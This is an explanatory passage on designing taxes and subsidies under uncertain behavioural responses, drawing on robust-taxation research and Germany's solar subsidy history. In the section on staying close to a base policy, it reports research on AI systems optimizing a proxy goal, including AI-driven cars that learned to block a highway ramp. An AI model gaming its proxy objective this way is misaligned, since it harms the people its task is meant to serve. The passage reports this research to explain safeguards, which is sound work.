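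For some subsidies, a government can set a cap without knowing how people will respond. In the solar example, an extra panel costs more than it is worth once the subsidy passes $77. The designer who wanted to double uptake paid $139 per panel, and the government spent $2.2 million. A $77 cap would have held spending to about $360,000. If people had responded as weakly as the simulation predicted, uptake would have risen by only 47 percent under the cap, but the extra panels needed to double it would have cost more than they were worth. Setting the cap correctly still requires an accurate estimate of the benefit.

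Governments can also lift a cap once it starts to matter. Germany's 2014 reform (pv magazine, *German cabinet approves renewable energy law reform*, 2014) limited subsidized solar capacity to 52 gigawatts. The government removed that limit in June 2020, as installations approached it (PV Tech, *German solar subsidy cap formally lifted*, 2020).

### Choosing for several elasticities at once

A designer who takes both 0.1 and 0.5 seriously can work out what each rate would lose under each elasticity.

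| How the designer chooses | Rate | Loss per person if the elasticity is 0.1 | Loss per person if it is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the simulated 0.1 | 91% | $0 | $6,600 |
| Trusts it, under a 50% cap | 50% | $12,900 | $1,900 |
| Maximizes revenue in the worst case | 67% | $6,100 | $0 |
| Minimizes the largest regret | 80% | $1,700 | $1,700 |

Maximizing worst-case revenue here amounts to ignoring the lower elasticity. At any tax rate above today's 30 percent, revenue is lower if people respond strongly, so the worst case is always an elasticity of 0.5, and the designer picks the best rate for that elasticity.

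Minimizing the largest regret takes both elasticities into account. As the rate rises from 67 percent, the loss under an elasticity of 0.5 grows from zero, while the loss under 0.1 shrinks from $6,100. The two losses are equal at about 80 percent, where each is $1,700, or 3.4 percent of today's income. Any other rate would lose more under one of the two elasticities. The economist Charles Manski has proposed this method, called minimax regret, for cases where a planner has no credible probabilities.

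A designer who can assign probabilities to the possible values can maximize average revenue instead. If 0.1 and 0.5 are equally likely, the resulting rate is also about 80 percent. It rises to 87 percent if the chance of 0.1 is 80 percent, and falls to 72 percent if that chance is only 20 percent.

Minimax regret does not depend on those probabilities, but the most extreme elasticities on the list determine the answer. If the list were 0.1 and 0.9, the rate would be 74 percent and the largest regret would double to about $3,500. If the real elasticity is 0.9 and the designer left it off the list, a rate of 80 percent loses $5,600.

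### Robust methods that disagree about the top rate

Recent work on robust income taxes points in different directions, because the researchers are unsure about different things.

Lockwood and colleagues got their rise of 5 to 7 points in top tax rates by maximizing average welfare over the range of elasticities that economists consider possible. A flat tax shows why uncertainty can have this effect. At a rate of 80 percent, average income in the running example is $44,100 if the elasticity is 0.1 and $26,700 if it is 0.5. There is more income to tax when people respond weakly, so that case counts for more in average revenue. Weighting by income lowers the average elasticity from 0.3 to 0.25 and raises the best rate from 77 percent to 80 percent.

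Whether this reasoning favors a higher or lower tax rate depends on the current rate. In the simulations, the best rates are well above current American ones, so a higher elasticity means less income after the reform. If current rates were too high, a reform would lower them, and income would grow most where people respond strongly. The reasoning would then favor a lower rate.

Lockwood and colleagues estimate the gain from allowing for uncertainty at $138 billion a year, or 0.7 percent of consumption, if the government's budget has to balance only on average across the possible elasticities. If the budget has to balance whatever the elasticity is, the gain is $37 billion, and welfare can fall if the elasticity proves very high.

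*Robust bounds on optimal tax progressivity* (Bhandari, Borovička and Yao, 2025) models a government that is unsure how many highly productive people there are. The government chooses a tax schedule as if an opponent will then look at all the populations that are statistically hard to distinguish from the expected one and pick the most damaging. The opponent mostly removes top earners, because they pay so much of the tax. A high marginal rate at some income discourages people at that income from earning more and raises money from everyone above it, so it becomes less attractive if there may be few people above it.

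Without such doubts, the best marginal rate for someone with 20 times the average income is above 68 percent. With them, the rate peaks at 57.5 percent for people with about 7.5 times the average income, drops to 40 percent at 100 times, and approaches zero at still higher incomes. Output is about 2 percent higher than it would be without the doubts, but transfers to the poorest households are about 8 percent lower. The fall to zero depends on how Bhandari and colleagues limit the opponent. If the government is confident that the top of the distribution will keep roughly its usual shape, the rate levels off at about 58 percent.

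Bhandari and colleagues also consider doubts about elasticities, starting from the survey of economists by Lockwood and colleagues. The survey supports higher top rates if the government trusts its probabilities. Bhandari and colleagues instead assume that the government distrusts them and fears that the highest earners respond most strongly. They set the strength of this fear to match a study of a Californian tax increase, which put the elasticity at 2.6 to 3.0 for people earning about $5 million a year. The best rate then falls to 37 percent at 20 times the average income and 24 percent at 100 times.

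Vairo (2025) supposes in *Robustly Optimal Income Taxation* that the government doesn't know all the ways people can earn money, some of which may be risky. Suppose a tax takes 50 percent of the first $50,000 and 30 percent of anything above that. Someone with a safe income of $50,000 pays $25,000 and keeps $25,000. If they switch to a venture that is equally likely to pay nothing or $100,000, they keep $30,000 on average and the government gets only $20,000. A tax whose marginal rate falls with income therefore rewards people for taking risks at the government's expense. Vairo proves that a government that prepares for the worst case can always do at least as well with marginal rates that never fall as income rises.

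This extends a result by Gabriel Carroll, who showed in 2015 that a linear contract is best for an employer who knows only some of the actions a worker could take. In tax terms, if all workers are alike and only revenue counts, the best worst-case tax is flat. The proof covers only the form of the tax, and the rate still depends on what the government believes about the actions it knows about.

Suppose the government knows only that people can earn $50,000 from work they would do for as little as $12,500. Under a flat tax of 50 percent, this work leaves them $12,500 better off than not working. They would choose something else only if it left them at least as well off, so they must keep at least $12,500 and pay at least $12,500 in tax. No other tax guarantees more. But if the model is wrong and people would need $25,000 to do the work, a 50 percent tax leaves them no better off than not working,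 and the government can't count on any revenue. The best guarantee is then $4,300, from a tax of 29 percent. A flat tax is the best form in both cases, but the best rate depends on how much people need to be paid to do the work. Vairo similarly notes that the shape of the best tax depends on details such as the mix of workers and the government's attitude to inequality.

These methods also leave the designer a lot of room for choice. A designer can justify a high top rate by professing doubts about the average elasticity, or a low one by professing doubts about the number of top earners, and can cite a sound proof in either case.

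### Staying close to what the data cover

A simulation that matches today's economy is most reliable near today's policy. The designer could therefore penalize moves away from current policy and accept a large change only if the predicted gain outweighs the penalty.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive such a penalty for AI systems that optimize a stand-in for the real goal. They assume that the stand-in and the real goal have a correlation of r in the situations that arise under an existing base policy. For a new policy,

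real gain ≥ (gain on the stand-in − √(1 − r²) × D) / r.

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. D measures how far the new policy shifts the mix of situations, and it grows quickly if rare situations become common. Suppose r is 0.8 and a policy scores 0.9 higher on the stand-in. If D is 1, the real gain is at least (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.8, or about 0.4. If D is 2, the lower bound is negative, so the policy could do harm.

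They tested the penalty in several simulations, including the highway merge in which AI-driven cars learned to block a ramp. The table shows scores on the real goal, and numbers closer to zero are better. Scores for traffic and blood sugar are in thousands.

| Simulation | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on unusual actions | Penalty on unusual situations | Trained on the real goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
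| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin for diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Staying close to the base policy prevented the disasters in all three cases. But in two of them, it improved on the base policy only when the penalty for departing from that policy applied to the resulting situations and not just to actions. A controller that gives slightly less insulin each time hardly changes its actions, yet the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. Small differences in a subsidy can also have large effects. In Northern Ireland, the subsidy exceeded the cost of fuel by less than a penny per unit of heat, which was enough to make heating an empty building profitable.

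The scores somewhat overstate how well the penalty would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report the penalty strength that did best on the real goal, which a designer normally can't observe. Their guarantee also covers errors in the goal, not errors in the model, and it excludes situations that never arise under the base policy. A government that has only ever charged a 30 percent tax rate has no data on how people behave at 35 percent, so it would have to try the new rate to find out.

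### Moving in steps and measuring again

Trying new rates can work well even with a poor model. *On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing* (Besbes and Zeevi, 2012) studies a seller who wrongly assumes that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. The seller tries two nearby prices, fits a line to the sales, moves to the price that would be best if the line were right, and repeats the process. For many kinds of curved demand, the price converges to the true best one. This works because the line has about the right height and slope near the current price, so it shows which way to move even though it is wrong about distant prices.

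In simulations with two kinds of curved demand, the seller, who assumed demand was a straight line, earned 80 to 97 percent of the highest possible revenue over 1,000 periods. The seller earned 87 to 95 percent when demand really was a straight line, so the wrong assumption cost little revenue.

Suppose the designer in the running example is allowed to raise the tax only from 30 to 35 percent at first. The simulation predicts that average income will fall by 0.7 percent, but it actually falls by 3.6 percent. People keep 7.1 percent less of each extra dollar, so the real elasticity must be about 0.5. The designer can correct the model before raising the tax further.

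In real data, ordinary income growth can differ from the forecast. If it differs by one percentage point, the estimated elasticity moves by 0.14 after a five-point step and by 0.7 after a one-point step. Bigger steps therefore give a more reliable estimate but do more harm if they go the wrong way. People also need years to respond fully, as the Danish wage study showed. A designer who measures the response after a year could find a low elasticity every time and keep raising the rate. But if the designer waits three years between five-point steps, the tax would take about 20 years to go from 30 to 67 percent.

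Besbes and Zeevi found that the method can fail if the model has only one number to adjust. Suppose the simulation assumes that people would earn $51,800 on average without any tax, when they would really earn $59,800. The designer updates only the elasticity, without a limit on the size of each step. The tax rate jumps from 30 to 91 percent, drops to 69 and eventually settles at 72, when 67 would be best. The model fits average income exactly at 72 percent, so the designer sees no reason to change anything. This error costs only 1 percent of revenue, but in other cases the rate could swing back and forth forever. Comparing income at two different tax rates, as the seller does with prices, would reveal the mistake.

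Old data can also keep the designer from reaching the best policy. In one simulation, the best price was 2 and the seller started at 4.5. The price ended up close to 2 when the seller used only recent sales, but when the seller used all past sales, the most common price after 10,000 periods was still 2.75.

Updating a model can even leave the designer worse off. Nambiar, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2019), in *Dynamic Learning and Pricing with Model Misspecification*, consider a seller who sets prices using factors such as product features, but misjudges how those factors affect demand. The model's errors then vary with the price, and the seller mistakes their effect for the effect of the price. A government that cuts taxes in recessions could make the same mistake. Incomes would be low when taxes were low, so people would seem to respond less to taxes than they do, and the government would set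 its next tax rate too high.

Nambiar and colleagues solve this by adding small random changes to the price. In simulations with data from a chain of department stores, their method earned 8 to 20 percent more than methods that ignored the problem. A government could do the same with an income tax by assigning towns slightly different rates by lottery. This would give a cleaner estimate, but many taxpayers might consider it unfair.

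### Letting the rate react to uptake

With a subsidy, the government sets the price and people decide the quantity. It could instead set the quantity, for example by paying for a fixed number of solar panels. In 1974, Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out which is better when a planner is unsure about producers' costs. The expected advantage of setting the price is

σ² × (c − k) / (2c²).

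Here σ² is the variance of the planner's error about the cost of one more unit, c is how steeply that cost rises with output, and k is how steeply the benefit of one more unit falls. Setting the price is better if c is larger than k. If every solar panel brings the same $100 benefit, k is zero, so a fixed subsidy is better.

A slightly wrong price can do a lot of damage when c is small. If each new solar plant costs about the same as the last, a price slightly above that cost attracts a great many plants and a price slightly below it attracts none. Spain's experience in 2007 and 2008 was close to this.

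Weitzman also considered a planner who doesn't know how strongly producers respond to the price. This replaces k in the formula with k × (1 + δ²), where δ is the typical error in the planner's estimate of the response, as a share of the average response. If c is 1 and k is 0.8, a planner who knows the response should set the price, but one whose estimate is typically off by 70 percent should set the quantity.

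A cap on total spending is a simple way to control quantity. If the government in the solar example had capped spending at the forecast $277,000, it would have paid for its 2,000 panels instead of 16,000. It would still have paid four times as much per panel as necessary, and some buyers would have missed out.

A government can also adjust a tax until it gets the quantity it wants. In *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment* (1971), Baumol and Oates observed that taxes equal to the damage from pollution had rarely proved feasible. They suggested choosing an acceptable level of pollution and changing the tax until polluters reach it. The government doesn't need to estimate in advance how strongly polluters will respond to the tax, but it still has to choose a sensible target.

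Germany wrote such adjustments into its solar subsidies. In 2010, the payment for new installations was due to fall by 9 percent a year, plus one percentage point for each gigawatt installed beyond a target of 3.5, up to a maximum of 13 percent (pv magazine, 2010). This was too slow. Even at the maximum rate, the $139 subsidy in the solar example would take ten years to fall to $35. The German Environment Ministry's *Environment Minister Röttgen* describes a plan to bring part of the next cut forward to July 2011, but installations stayed well above the target. In 2012 they reached about 7.6 gigawatts, and the energy news site Recharge reports that the boom led to a law with faster cuts.

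By July 2013, the payment was falling by 1.8 percent a month, or about 20 percent a year. According to pv magazine's *Germany* (2013), these small cuts ended the rush to install panels before each large cut. The German Environment Ministry's *Reform of photovoltaics support proves a great success* put the extra cost of systems installed in 2013 at €300 million, down from €2.2 billion for those installed in 2010. Panels had also become much cheaper, so the automatic cuts were not the only reason the extra cost fell.

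The rule later led to too few installations instead of too many. The 2014 reform aimed for 2,400 to 2,600 megawatts a year and cut payments by a basic 0.5 percent a month, with larger cuts if installations exceeded the target and smaller ones if they fell short. Installations dropped to 1,437 megawatts in 12 months, and Recharge reports that the cuts stopped for the first time. Recharge also reports that only 1,367 megawatts were added in the year to February 2016, and that the payment for mid-sized systems had not changed since September. The rule could stop a payment from falling, but it did little to revive a market that had already shrunk. Germany is now moving away from guaranteed payments. S&P Global reports that a law the cabinet backed in July 2026 will require new installations to sell their power on the market.

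An income tax could have a similar trigger. A law could schedule several increases and cancel the next one if taxable income falls more than forecast.

### Taking the elasticity away from the designer

The designer who kept the most convenient of 20 simulations set a tax of 89 percent and lost 23 percent of the attainable revenue, because the real elasticity was 0.5. If an outside panel had fixed the elasticity at 0.4 before anyone proposed a rate, the designer would have set a tax of 71 percent and lost less than 1 percent. Even if the panel had chosen 0.25, the loss would have been only 7 percent.

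The designer could still choose the welfare weight, but no weight between zero and one justifies a rate above 71 percent when the elasticity is 0.4. The panel's number therefore caps the rate, and the panel has to defend that number with evidence. The Dutch bureau that receives the parties' tax plans before elections plays a similar role, since no party picks the model used to evaluate its plan.

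A survey of experts like the one by Lockwood and colleagues could supply a range of elasticities with probabilities instead of a single number. The experts would have to know which policy the estimates are for, because an elasticity that suits a flat tax can be badly wrong for a schedule of brackets. They may also share the errors of the published research. If the designer appoints the experts, the designer can influence the estimates by choosing whom to ask, much as they could by choosing the model.

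Whether the other remedies restrain this designer depends mostly on who controls them. A 50 percent cap set by the legislature would have reduced the loss from 23 to 8 percent, whichever simulation the designer preferred. Choosing a rate with several elasticities in mind offers no such protection if the designer picks the elasticities. Minimizing the largest regret over 0.05 and 0.15, a list that looks cautious, still gives a rate of about 91 percent.

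If the law limits each tax increase to five points, a convenient model can be used to justify only one increase at a time. Tax records then show how people responded, but somebody other than the designer has to examine them. In Northern Ireland, the department that ran the heating subsidy was also responsible for reviewing it and never did.

Automatic subsidy cuts depend on how many panels people install, so a convenient forecast can't prevent them, but politicians still can. Freshfields (2021), a law firm, notes that Germany's 2021 renewable energy law relaxed the automatic cuts for solar power. Weitzman anticipated this kind of problem in a footnote about pollution control. He wrote that if an executive agency sets prices while the legislature sets quantities, prices are easier to adjust, but the agency may be more likely to give in to special interests.
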